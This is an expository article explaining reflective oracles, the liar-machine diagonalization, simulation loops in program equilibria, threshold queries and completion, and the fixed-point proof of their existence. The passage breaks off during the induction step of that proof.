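# Reflective oracles and machines that query their own predictor

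## Why prediction fails when the predicted machine consults the predictor

A reflective oracle is an idealized predictor from theoretical computer science. It answers yes-or-no questions about what a program will probably output, and its answers stay correct even when that program consults the same oracle before acting. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea to give game theory a new foundation. Researchers have since used these oracles to define ideal learning machines whose surroundings contain equally powerful machines.

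Most predictions don't affect what they predict. A forecast of rain, for example, doesn't change whether it rains. But if a program can read a prediction of its own behavior before it acts, it may respond in a way that makes the prediction false. In other cases, the predictor never produces a prediction at all.

### Machines, coins and oracles

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, describes it as a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. The machine has finitely many internal states. At every step it reads the current cell, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether it moves left or right. It stops when it reaches a terminal state, but on some inputs it never reaches one. A universal machine takes a description of any other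 machine and an input, and reproduces what that machine would do. The model sets no limit on time or memory.

A probabilistic Turing machine can also flip coins, which Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, represents as an extra tape of fair random bits. On a given input, the machine outputs 0 with some probability and 1 with some probability. The two probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some runs may go on forever.

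No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a machine H could. We could then use H to build a program D that takes the text of a program x and checks whether x stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if x would stop, and stops if x would loop. When D is given its own text, it must therefore loop if it stops and stop if it loops. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

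An oracle is a black box that solves any instance of a fixed problem in one step, even if no machine could compute the answer. A halting oracle, for instance, determines whether any given ordinary Turing machine halts. A probabilistic oracle machine is a machine that can flip coins and send yes-or-no queries to an oracle.

### How a program gets hold of its own source code

A program cannot contain a full copy of its own text, because the copy would have to be as long as the whole program. Rubinstein shows how a four-command program can still recognize itself by storing only the text of its last three commands, from which the first can be reconstructed. The first command writes this stored text on the tape. The remaining commands check that the program under inspection has four commands, that its last three match the text on the tape, and that its first is the instruction to write that text.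 If everything matches, the machine prints C, and otherwise it prints D.

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. The existence of quines follows from Kleene's second recursion theorem. By this theorem, for any program F that takes a program text and some data x as inputs, there is a program e that does on x exactly what F does on the pair (e, x). A programmer can therefore write "let s be my own source code" as a line of any program. The same technique yields two programs that each have access to the other's source code.

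Rubinstein's C and D stand for "cooperate" and "defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. If both players submit the self-recognizing program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. The program decides by comparing texts, without predicting what its opponent will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two slightly different versions of it, perhaps from different communities of programmers, would therefore defect against each other. A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, and the obvious way to find that out is to run the opponent.

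### Simulation without end

Suppose program A predicts program B's output by running B, and B predicts A's output by running A. Then A runs B, which runs A, and so on without end. Faster hardware does not help, because each run waits for an answer from the next, and there is no last run to supply the first answer.

Clever design can sometimes break this loop. Cooper and colleagues describe a program of Oesterheld's for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another, so all the runs above it can finish. With ε at one tenth, the chain contains ten program runs on average. In a three-player game where each program simulates both of its opponents, each run starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average.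 This is more than one whenever ε is below one half, and the tree of simulations may then grow forever. Cooper and colleagues restore halting by giving all the programs a shared random sequence that determines how deep the simulations can go. Each program removes some numbers from the front of the sequence before passing it to the programs it simulates, so each layer is closer to the depth at which simulation stops.

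These repairs are limited because the program at the bottom acts without predicting anyone, and the designs guarantee halting only against opponents that behave suitably. But they show that the endless loop comes from one particular method of prediction, so a predictor that worked differently might avoid it.

### The program that does the opposite

Such a predictor P, whatever its method, takes the text of a program, always finishes, and returns 0 or 1 as its forecast of that program's output. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a program L that obtains its own source code, runs P on it, and outputs the opposite of the forecast. P is therefore wrong about L, even though L is an ordinary program that always stops. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls a program of this kind a "liar" machine. Logicians call the method diagonalization, and it also rules out H in the halting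 problem.

The argument assumes only that P always answers, that it always gives the same answer to the same question, and that L can call it. No step depends on how long P takes or how much memory it uses, so unlimited computing power does not prevent the failure. If P is improved, L can call the improved version.

A predictor can avoid false predictions if it sometimes runs forever instead of answering, as a pair of machines described by Rubinstein shows. The first finds its own description and uses the universal machine to compute how its opponent would respond to it. It stops exactly when the opponent stops, and with the same output, so it never makes a false prediction. The second machine also computes what its opponent does, but changes the result before printing it. When the two face each other, neither ever stops, because any output from the first would have to be both equal to and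 different from the output of the second. A deterministic machine therefore cannot always answer and always be right. Rubinstein also shows that no machine can determine beforehand, for every opponent, whether that opponent will stop when given the machine as input.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

A machine with a halting oracle can avoid getting stuck on an ordinary program that never stops. It checks whether the program halts and runs it only if it does, so it can predict every ordinary Turing machine. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that this fails if the opponent has a halting oracle too, because the opponent is then no longer an ordinary Turing machine and the oracle cannot determine whether it halts. A stronger oracle could settle the halting problem for machines with the first oracle, but not for machines with the stronger oracle. However many times this step is repeated,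 each new oracle covers only machines with weaker oracles.

Kusum notes the same pattern for predictors that aim to do nearly as well as every hypothesis in a large class. For any deterministic oracle A, machines that use A cannot compute the best such predictor. Machines that use the next oracle up can compute it, but that oracle also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and they cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class. In *Topological truth predicates*, Fallenstein (2014) attributes a well-known limit of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect learning agent, to the same problem. AIXI cannot represent a world that contains a second AIXI, because it avoids contradiction only by being more computationally powerful than everything in the worlds it considers.

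*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a weaker oracle, which must give the right output for any program that halts but may give any answer for a program that loops. This oracle doesn't have to decide whether a program halts, but it still fails. The liar machine queries the oracle about its own output, receives a 0 or a 1, prints the other and halts, so the exemption for loops doesn't apply. A liar machine can refute any oracle that covers the machines that use it and gives one definite answer to each question.

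### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two players simultaneously choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine both players as Turing machines with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the world, including each other's source code. Each machine is deterministic, so its choice is definitely heads or tails. Suppose the first plays heads. The second predicts this and plays tails, but the first predicts that and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the first plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. This is the liar machine's contradiction split between two players, since the first copies the choice it predicts and the second reverses it.

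Game theorists avoid the collapse by letting players randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and a Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, possibly mixed, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first player wins with probability q by showing heads and 1 − q by showing tails. If q is above one half, the first player should always show heads, but then the second player should never show heads, which makes q zero. A q below one half fails for the same reason, with heads and tails swapped. The first player does equally well with either action only when q is one half, and by the same reasoning the first player must also show heads with probability one half. The game's only equilibrium is therefore for both players to flip fair coins. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at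 least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomize.

A machine may run forever, so Rubinstein gives each player a default action that counts as the move when the machine produces none. If the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a machine that responds optimally to every opposing machine without randomizing. In Matching Pennies no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, so the players cannot both have such a machine, because one of them would lose when the two machines played each other. If both defaults are heads, the first player, who wins when the pennies match, can win every time by simulating the opponent and copying its move. If the opponent never stops, neither does the simulation, and both players show heads by default. If the second player's default is tails instead, the second player can win every time with a machine that simulates the opponent and reverses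 its move. A convention about what happens when a program hangs therefore decides which player can be perfectly rational, which is a weak basis for a theory of rational play.

The economist Ken Binmore had seen the difficulty a decade earlier. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) supposed that a game opens with the players exchanging the code numbers of their programs. A perfectly rational machine ought then to be able to predict its opponent. A universal machine can do this, but in the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore says it cannot predict "perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Someone outside the game can run both programs and watch, but a player would have to run its own program as part of the prediction. In this sense, Binmore considered perfect rationality an unattainable ideal.

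### Opponents as an ordinary part of the environment

Mixed strategies remove the contradiction, but Fallenstein and colleagues object to how classical game theory introduces them. The theory requires a game's players to be listed and treats them as a special kind of object, whereas real players are physical things, made of the same matter as rocks and clouds and subject to the same laws. Fallenstein and colleagues want an agent that reasons about its whole environment as one program, which can include opponents without listing them separately. The agent, its opponents and the environment would all have access to the same oracle, which avoids the liar machine's contradiction by answering some questions at random.

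Fallenstein and colleagues grant that perfect reasoners of this kind are unrealistic. Rubinstein doubts that computability results tell us much about real limits on rationality, and thinks the more interesting difficulties come from plainer limits on time, machine size and the ability to calculate. That seems right for a theory of actual players. But Fallenstein and colleagues want to separate the problems caused by limited computing power from those caused by being part of the world one reasons about. When unlimited machines play Matching Pennies, only the second kind of problem remains.

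Reflective oracles grew out of a probabilistic logic that escapes many classical paradoxes of self-reference. Christiano and three co-authors developed this logic, which first became public in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike credits Taylor and Fallenstein with developing reflective oracles from Christiano's ideas. In a comment on Fallenstein's 2014 post, Christiano dated an early oracle version to conversations with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and with Taylor in spring 2013.

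## What a reflective oracle answers and when it may answer at random

A query to a reflective oracle is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability above p when it runs with this same oracle. The oracle returns a 0 or a 1. Fallenstein and colleagues begin with machines that stop with probability 1 and then output either 0 or 1. Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1, and O(M, p) for the oracle's answer. The oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every such query:

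- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, so the oracle may always answer 1, always answer 0, or choose between them at random with any probabilities. If we read 1 as "P(M = 1) is at least p" and 0 as "P(M = 1) is at most p", both answers are true in this case.

These conditions are harder to meet than they look, because P(M = 1) itself depends on the oracle. If M makes queries, different answers may change how often M outputs 1, and that may change which answers are correct. The definition therefore determines whether a complete set of answers is correct, but not how to find a correct set. A fixed-point theorem shows that at least one exists.

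Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, so if a machine makes the same query twice, the two answers are independent, like two flips of one biased coin. The probability of answering 1 on each query therefore describes the oracle completely. In queries about any one machine, the oracle can answer randomly at no more than one threshold p. At any other threshold, it gives the same answer every time.

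### Two liar machines

The simplest liar machine M queries the oracle O about itself at threshold 0.5 and outputs 1 − O(M, 0.5). Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M outputs 1 exactly when the answer is 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − x.

If P(M = 1) is above 0.5, the oracle must always answer 1, so x = 1 and P(M = 1) = 0, a contradiction. If P(M = 1) is below 0.5, the oracle must always answer 0, so x = 0 and P(M = 1) = 1, also a contradiction. P(M = 1) must therefore be exactly 0.5, which requires x = 0.5. The definition permits this answer because it lets the oracle randomize in this case, and only in this case. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip.

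Other liar machines can require a biased coin. Let M output 1 − O(M, 0.3). If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then M again outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer 1, so M would never output 1. If it were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer 0, so M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − x must be exactly 0.3 and x must be 0.7.

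For this second liar, the oracle's answer is random only at p = 0.3. A query with p = 0.29 always returns 1, and a query with p = 0.31 always returns 0. These answers correctly show that the liar outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle avoids a false prediction because it gives only this probability, not the output the liar will print on a particular run.

Because repeated calls are independent, a machine that queries the oracle more than once can force it to answer with less simple probabilities. Suppose M makes the query (M, 0.5) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. Then P(M = 1) = (1 − x)². By the same reasoning as before, this must equal 0.5, so x is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293. If the oracle repeated its first answer, the second call would make no difference and x would be 0.5. Some machines leave the oracle's answer undetermined. For example, a machine that outputs whatever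 the oracle answers about it has several consistent answers.

### Why the oracle does not print the probability

No oracle can print P(M = 1) itself for every machine M. Suppose one printed a number v for each machine. We could then write a machine that reads its own v and outputs 1 if v is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Its true probability of outputting 1 would be 1 if v is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so v would be wrong in both cases. Randomizing does not help, because the true probability is a single number, and an oracle that printed different numbers on different calls would be wrong on some of them.

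The machine's probability of outputting 1 never equals v because it jumps from 1 to 0 as v rises past 0.5, skipping the values in between. A threshold query gives the machine only a coin flip, and the machine's output probability depends smoothly on the coin's bias. In the first liar machine, 1 − x falls steadily from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1, so it must equal 0.5 somewhere. The oracle's own rule also jumps, from always answering 0 to always answering 1 as P(M = 1) rises past p, but at exactly p the oracle may answer 1 with any probability in between.

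### Recovering the probability by binary search

A machine can still use threshold queries to find P(M = 1) as precisely as it needs. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and queries the midpoint, 0.5. It keeps the upper half if the answer is 1 and the lower half if the answer is 0, then repeats the process on the half it kept. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to less than a thousandth and twenty to less than a millionth.

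A random answer does no harm here, because if the midpoint is exactly P(M = 1), both halves contain the right number as an endpoint. For the first liar machine, the opening query is at 0.5 and the answer is a coin flip. If the first answer is 1, the search moves to the upper half, gets 0 at 0.75 and again at 0.625, and closes in on 0.5 from above. If the first answer is 0, the search closes in from below. Either way it converges on 0.5, but no finite number of queries can establish that the value is exactly 0.5. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that the oracle avoids diagonalization through this uncertainty at the boundary.

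Suppose a machine is built to recreate the forbidden jump. It searches for its own probability of outputting 1 in ten steps, takes the midpoint of the last interval as its estimate, and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 0.5 and 1 if it is below. The first query alone decides which side of 0.5 the estimate falls on, so the machine behaves like the first liar and outputs 1 half the time. Its estimate is always correct to within a thousandth, even though it always outputs the bit that the estimate makes less likely.

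The search needs only M's source code, which it puts into the queries, and it never runs M. Two machines can therefore each estimate the other's probabilities with ten queries and then act, without simulating each other in an endless loop.

### Machines that may run forever

The definition so far leaves out machines that may never stop. This is a serious gap for a predictor meant to consider every possible program, because the halting problem means that no machine can filter out such machines beforehand. In *Multibit reflective oracles*, Fallenstein, posting as Benya_Fallenstein (2015), notes that asking the oracle to do the filtering leads to the same contradiction.

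The output probabilities of such a machine form a semimeasure, which is an assignment of probabilities whose total may fall short of 1. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to such machines by keeping the first condition and replacing the second:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 0) > 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.5. It must answer 0 for every p above 0.8, because counting every endless run as a 1 would raise the probability of a 1 only to 0.8. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the two conditions don't restrict its answer. This gap is 0.3 wide, the probability that M runs forever. If a machine stops with probability 1, the gap shrinks to a point and the conditions reduce to the original definition.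 Runs that end in an output other than 0 or 1 count as endless.

The existence proof of Fallenstein and colleagues yields an oracle that is more constrained than these conditions require. It assigns each machine a single number q in the gap, which we can call the crossover value. The oracle answers 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q, and it may randomize only when p equals q. If q is 0.6 in the example, the oracle answers as it would for a machine that always stops and outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. In effect, the oracle has added 0.1 of the lost probability to the output 1 and 0.2 to the output 0. The resulting probability distribution is the completion of M. Binary search still works, but now finds q.

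There is no fact about what M would have output had it stopped, so completion cannot reveal one. For a machine that never stops, the definition allows any q from 0 to 1, and Wyeth and colleagues show that for every such q there is a reflective oracle that uses it. A single oracle may also complete two machines differently even if they output 0 and 1 with the same probabilities.

A variant of the liar shows how this freedom helps. Let M make the query (M, 0.5), output 1 if the answer is 0, and run forever if the answer is 1. The oracle cannot always answer 0, because M would then always output 1 and the answer should have been 1. But it can always answer 1. M then never outputs anything, so the oracle may use any q, and a q above 0.5 makes its answer correct. A program that queried the oracle about M would get answers that indicate a definite probability of outputting 1, and couldn't tell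 from them that M never stops.

A machine can also sample from the completion of M, which means that it outputs 1 with probability q, outputs 0 otherwise, and stops with probability 1. Wyeth and colleagues give a procedure that combines the binary search with fair coin flips. The search gives the binary digits of q, one per query. For each digit, the machine flips a coin to get 0 or 1, and it stops at the first place where the coin and the digit differ. It outputs 1 if the coin showed 0 there, and 0 if the coin showed 1. The flips are the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and the machine outputs 1 when that number is below q, which happens with probability q. Each flip has an even chance of differing from the digit, so the machine needs two queries on average.

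*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* raises an objection to completion. When a predictor mixes the forecasts of all programs and gives simpler programs more weight, the oracle divides up the probability lost to endless runs arbitrarily, which shifts the forecasts in ways unrelated to simplicity. The paper therefore also defines a different oracle, which answers threshold questions about one such predictor instead of about arbitrary machines and adds none of the lost probability to the forecasts. This oracle has two restrictions that a reflective oracle does not. Before each output bit, a machine must compute a limit on the number of queries it will make, without consulting the oracle, and each oracle works for only one choice of weights.

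### One crossover value or free choice in the gap

Leike and colleagues define a reflective oracle by the two conditions alone, without requiring a single crossover value. Their oracle may give any answers in the gap, so it may randomize at every threshold there, or even answer 0 at p = 0.6 and 1 at p = 0.7. Wyeth and colleagues call the stricter kind, whose answers switch from 1 to 0 at one value, a "step reflective oracle". Every step oracle also satisfies the looser definition, and the two definitions differ only for machines that may fail to produce a 0 or a 1.

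Under the looser definition, two binary searches for the same machine can converge to different numbers. For example, if a machine never stops, the gap runs from 0 to 1, and an oracle may answer 1 with probability 0.7 at every threshold. Each answer then fixes one binary digit at random, so each new search has a different limit. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability of a 1 as the average of these limits, which is 0.7 here. Every machine therefore still has a completion, but a single search no longer finds it.

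Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a second machine that runs the random search, uses coin flips to output 1 with the probability that the search approaches, and stops with probability 1. Because it stops, there is no gap, and an ordinary binary search on this machine finds the average. The looser version slightly simplifies the proof by Leike and colleagues that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right values. The step version simplifies completion, and Kusum uses it too.

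### More than two possible outputs

An agent may have more than two actions, so Wyeth and colleagues extend the definition to any finite alphabet of output symbols. Each query is now about whether the machine outputs a particular symbol with probability above p. Each symbol has its own crossover value, which must be at least the machine's actual probability of outputting that symbol.

One crossover value was enough for two outputs, because a value of q for the output 1 leaves 1 − q for the output 0, but three outputs need more than one. Suppose a machine outputs each of a, b and c with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.4. Taken alone, each crossover value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. But three values of 0.6 would add up to 1.8 and three values of 0.2 to only 0.6, so the definition requires the crossover values to sum to 1, as in a probability distribution. The oracle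 therefore has to divide the remaining 0.4 among the three outputs, for instance by choosing 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for c. No value can then exceed 0.6, because the other two add up to at least 0.4.

Wyeth and colleagues remark that the looser definition is hard to extend in this way. A separate search for each symbol would converge on a separate random number, so the averages need not sum to 1.

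Some settings need several alphabets because an agent outputs actions while its environment outputs observations. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for all the alphabets, since separate oracles would each have to answer questions about machines that call the others. They require the crossover values to sum to 1 within each alphabet. If a machine that should output an action outputs an observation, the oracle redistributes the probability of that output as if the machine had run forever.

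### Sequences of bits

Most predictors have to forecast a sequence, and a single output bit seems too little for that. The oracle in Benya_Fallenstein's post answers questions about machines that print one bit after another and can never erase what they have printed. A query consists of a machine, a finite string of bits and a threshold, and it asks whether the output starts with that string with probability above the threshold. (The post assigns the answers 0 and 1 the other way round.)

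Such a machine may print a few bits and then nothing more. The oracle's answers then describe an infinite sequence in which an arbitrary but fixed probability distribution supplies the missing bits. For example, if a machine always prints a single 1 and then loops, the oracle must assign the string 1 a probability of 1, but it may divide this between 10 and 11 in any proportion. The probability of each string must always equal the combined probability of its two one-bit extensions.

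This version replaced an earlier one. In *Forum Digest*, Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2015) recounts that Fallenstein's first oracle for Turing machines answered 0 about any program that did not halt with every possible oracle. This made it harder to define a predictor that mixes all programs, because some of them never halt. With the new oracle, a machine could pick a program at random, favoring short ones, and run it. If the program stopped producing output, the oracle would fill in the rest.

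Multi-bit oracles are no more powerful than single-bit ones. Benya_Fallenstein credits Marcello with building a multi-bit oracle from a single-bit oracle, although the construction needs three tricks. Shortly afterwards, jessicata reports, a simpler method made multi-bit queries unnecessary. It uses a machine that takes the bits so far as input and outputs only the next one, rather than printing a whole sequence. A query then consists of a machine, a history and a threshold, and binary search on the threshold gives the probability of the next bit.

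Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any string. If a machine outputs 1 at the start with probability 0.5, 1 after a 1 with probability 0.8, and 0 after 11 with probability 0.25, then the string 110 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. Completion also works one bit at a time. Wherever the machine might run forever, the crossover value gives a proper forecast for the next bit, so the completed machine assigns probabilities to strings of any length.

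The same method can handle larger alphabets by writing each symbol as a string of bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* encodes actions and observations this way, and notes that an agent's predictions then depend on the encoding.

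## The fixed-point proof that reflective oracles exist

A reflective oracle's answers determine the probability that each machine outputs 1, and those probabilities determine which answers are correct. Fallenstein and colleagues express this circular dependence as a map. Roughly, the map takes a complete set of answers, right or wrong, and returns every set of answers that would correctly describe machines that had received the first set. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this map, meaning a set of answers that is among those the map returns for it. To prove that one exists, they need to choose a map that meets the conditions of a general fixed-point theorem.

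### Kakutani's theorem and its extension

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a non-empty compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. If the set is the numbers from 0 to 1, the function's graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where output equals input.

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A circle without its interior is not convex, and a quarter turn of it has no fixed point. In finitely many dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. Every sequence of points in such a set has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The set of numbers greater than 0 and at most 1 is not compact, and halving has no fixed point there because its only fixed point is 0, which is not in the set.

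Kakutani's theorem of 1941 covers set-valued maps, which assign a whole set f(x) to each point x. A fixed point is now a point that belongs to its own set. The theorem again needs a non-empty compact convex set S, and it places two conditions on the map:

- For every x in S, f(x) is a non-empty convex subset of S.
- The graph of f is closed. This means that if inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, … converge to x, and outputs y₁, y₂, y₃, …, each taken from the corresponding set, converge to y, then y belongs to f(x).

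A continuous function is the special case in which every f(x) contains exactly one point.

Kakutani's theorem applies in finitely many dimensions, but an oracle needs a separate number for each of infinitely many queries. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore use Ky Fan's 1952 extension, which applies in any locally convex topological vector space. This is a space with a notion of closeness, where we can add and scale points and every point has convex neighborhoods as small as we like.

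Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved an extension of this kind by reducing it to the finite-dimensional case. Because S is compact, for any chosen degree of closeness there are finitely many points in S such that every point of S is close to at least one of them. These points span a finite-dimensional convex set inside S. Glicksberg enlarges each f(x) slightly so that it overlaps this smaller set, and Kakutani's theorem then gives a point that is close to its own f(x), though perhaps not in it. As the required closeness becomes stricter, these approximate fixed points accumulate at some point of S, again because S is compact. Since the graph of f is closed, that point is an exact fixed point.

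### The space of pairs

In the proof by Fallenstein and colleagues, each point of the space is a pair of functions called query and eval. Here query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is a candidate for the probability that M outputs 1. Both functions take values from 0 to 1, and at an arbitrary point they need not agree with each other or with any machine's actual behavior.

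A "machine" here includes its current tape contents and internal state, so a snapshot of a half-finished run is also a machine with its own eval number.

The proof uses eval numbers, even though the oracle's answers already determine how every machine behaves, because a machine's true output probability can jump when the probability of an answer changes only slightly. Suppose a machine repeats one query until it gets the answer 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with a probability of one in a million, the machine will eventually output 1, so its output probability is 1. If the oracle never answers 1, the machine runs forever and its output probability is 0. The eval numbers avoid such jumps because the map only compares each snapshot with the snapshots that can follow it one step later.

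There are countably many machines and countably many rational thresholds, so we can write any pair as one infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The set of all such lists is convex, because any weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1.

It is also compact, by Tychonoff's theorem, if convergence means that each number in the list converges separately. Given any sequence of lists, we can pick a subsequence along which the first number converges, then thin it out so that the second number converges too, and so on. If we take the first list from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on, we get a single subsequence along which every number converges. The proof doesn't need the numbers to converge at the same rate.

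### The rules of the map

The map takes an old pair (query, eval) and returns a set of new pairs (query′, eval′). A new pair belongs to the set if it obeys the following rules. For each machine M and threshold p:

- If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1.
- If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0.
- If eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) may be any number from 0 to 1.

The new eval number depends on what M does in its next step.

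| Next step of M | eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computation, leading to state N | eval(N) |
| Coin flip, leading to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′) |
| Query (K, p), leading to N if the answer is 0 and to N′ if it is 1 | (1 − s) × eval(N) + s × eval(N′), where s = query(K, p) |
| Halt with output 0 | 0 |
| Halt with output 1 | 1 |
| Halt with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |

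Every number on the right comes from the old pair, and the map updates all the numbers at once. It never runs a machine to the end. A query about another machine takes a single step and uses the old number for that query, so two machines that query the oracle about each other don't cause an endless loop.

### The liar machine in two numbers

The liar machine M makes the query (M, 0.5) and outputs the opposite of the answer. After the answer 0 it is about to output 1, and after the answer 1 it is about to output 0, so the eval numbers of these two states are 1 and 0. The only remaining variables are x = query(M, 0.5) and e = eval(M). The new e is (1 − x) × 1 + x × 0, or 1 − x. The new x is 1 if the old e is above 0.5, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is exactly 0.5.

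If we start with x = 1 and e = 1, the map sends (1, 1) to (1, 0), then to (0, 0), then to (0, 1), and then back to (1, 1). The only fixed point is (0.5, 0.5), the fair coin flip that every reflective oracle must use for this machine.

At a fixed point e must equal 1 − x, so we only need to track e. A stricter rule could always give a definite answer, say 1 when e is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This rule would send every e below 0.5 to 1 and every other e to 0. Its graph would be a horizontal line at height 1 over the left half of the square and another at height 0 over the right half. Neither line touches the diagonal, so the stricter rule has no fixed point. The set-valued rule adds the vertical segment that joins the two lines at e = 0.5, and this segment crosses the diagonal at height 0.5.

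Brouwer's theorem does not apply, because the rule is discontinuous at e = 0.5 whatever value it takes there. Always flipping a fair coin in balanced cases would work for this liar, but not for the liar with threshold 0.3, for which the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7.

Kakutani's conditions require that the oracle be free to answer 1 with any probability at the threshold. The answer is 1 just above the threshold and 0 just below it, and the graph must be closed, so both answers must be allowed at the threshold. Convexity then requires allowing every probability in between. If the oracle could only answer 0 or 1 with certainty, the graph at e = 0.5 would contain only the end points of the two horizontal lines, at heights 1 and 0, and neither is on the diagonal.

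We could make the rule continuous by replacing the jump with a steep ramp, so that query′(M, p) rises steadily from 0 to 1 as eval(M) goes from p − 0.01 to p + 0.01. Brouwer's theorem then applies to the liar machines, but the resulting oracle is slightly wrong. For the liar with threshold 0.3, the oracle at the fixed point answers 1 with probability about 0.696, so the liar outputs 1 with probability about 0.304. Because this is above 0.3, a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 every time. As the ramp narrows, the oracle's probability of answering 1 approaches the correct 0.7, but some error remains at any positive width.

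### Checking the conditions

The space of pairs is non-empty, compact and convex, so we only need to check the map. Given an old pair, the rules either prescribe one value for a new number or let it be anything from 0 to 1. The rules never conflict, because only one applies to each new number, and no new number depends on another. Each prescribed value is between 0 and 1, since it is 0, 1, an old number or a weighted average of old numbers. The set of permitted new pairs is therefore non-empty. It is also convex, because averaging two permitted pairs doesn't change the prescribed numbers and keeps the free ones between 0 and 1.

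Convexity would be harder to prove without eval. For a machine that never stops, the oracle may use any crossover value, so one permitted oracle might switch from 1 to 0 at 0.2 and another at 0.8. Their average answers at random at every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, so it has no single crossover value. The map avoids this problem because the old eval(M) sets the crossover value for all the new answers about M.

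To show that the graph is closed, take a sequence of old pairs that converges to (query, eval), and a sequence of permitted new pairs that converges to (query′, eval′). We need to show that the limit of the new pairs obeys the rules for the limit of the old pairs. Each rule for eval′ is an equation that uses at most three old numbers and only adds and multiplies them, so we can take the limit of both sides.

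The rules for query′ contain a jump, so they need more care. Suppose eval(M) is above p in the limit, for example 0.52 when p is 0.5. The old eval numbers converge to 0.52, so from some point on they are all above 0.5 and the new answer is always 1. Its limit is therefore 1, as the rule requires. The same reasoning shows that the limit is 0 when eval(M) is below p in the limit. If eval(M) is exactly p in the limit, the new answers may converge to any value from 0 to 1, and the rule permits all of them.

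This argument uses sequences to test the graph, which is enough if closeness in the space is defined by a distance. Some infinite-dimensional spaces have no suitable distance, as Wyeth pointed out in a comment on Benya_Fallenstein's post. Wyeth and colleagues fill in the step: this space has a suitable distance because each point is a countable list of numbers. One such distance between two lists is half the difference between their first numbers, plus a quarter of the difference between their second numbers, plus an eighth of the difference between their third numbers, and so on.

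### From a fixed point to a reflective oracle

The theorem now guarantees a pair (query, eval) that is one of its own permitted new pairs. Let O be the oracle that answers 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). The rules for query make O's answers about M switch from 1 to 0 at eval(M). O is therefore reflective if eval(M) lies in the range that M's true output probabilities allow:

P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0)

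Fallenstein and colleagues prove this by induction on running time. The claim for a time limit T is that, for every machine M, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. (They describe the upper bound as the probability of returning something other than 0 in that time, which is correct if unfinished runs count as "other than 0".)

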